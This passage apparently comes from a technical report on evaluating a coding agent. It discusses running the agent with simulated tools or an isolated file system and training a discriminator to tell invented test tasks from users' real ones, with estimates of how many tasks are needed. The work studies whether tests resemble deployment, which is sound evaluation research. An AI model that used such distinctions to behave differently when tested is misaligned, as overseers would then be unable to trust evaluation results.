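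The evaluator can safely run the coding agent from this report's first section with simulated tools, and with real tools on an isolated file system, so only the last link, from invented tasks to users' own, may need a discriminator. A fine-tuned copy of the agent, with a shell in a snapshot of each repository, would be a good choice. If its accuracy were exactly one half, a large developer could collect the roughly 27,000 held-out tasks needed for a margin of 0.01. A margin of 0.001 would require 2.7 million, and an evaluator with that many users' tasks could learn more by replaying them with the agent and counting what it does.
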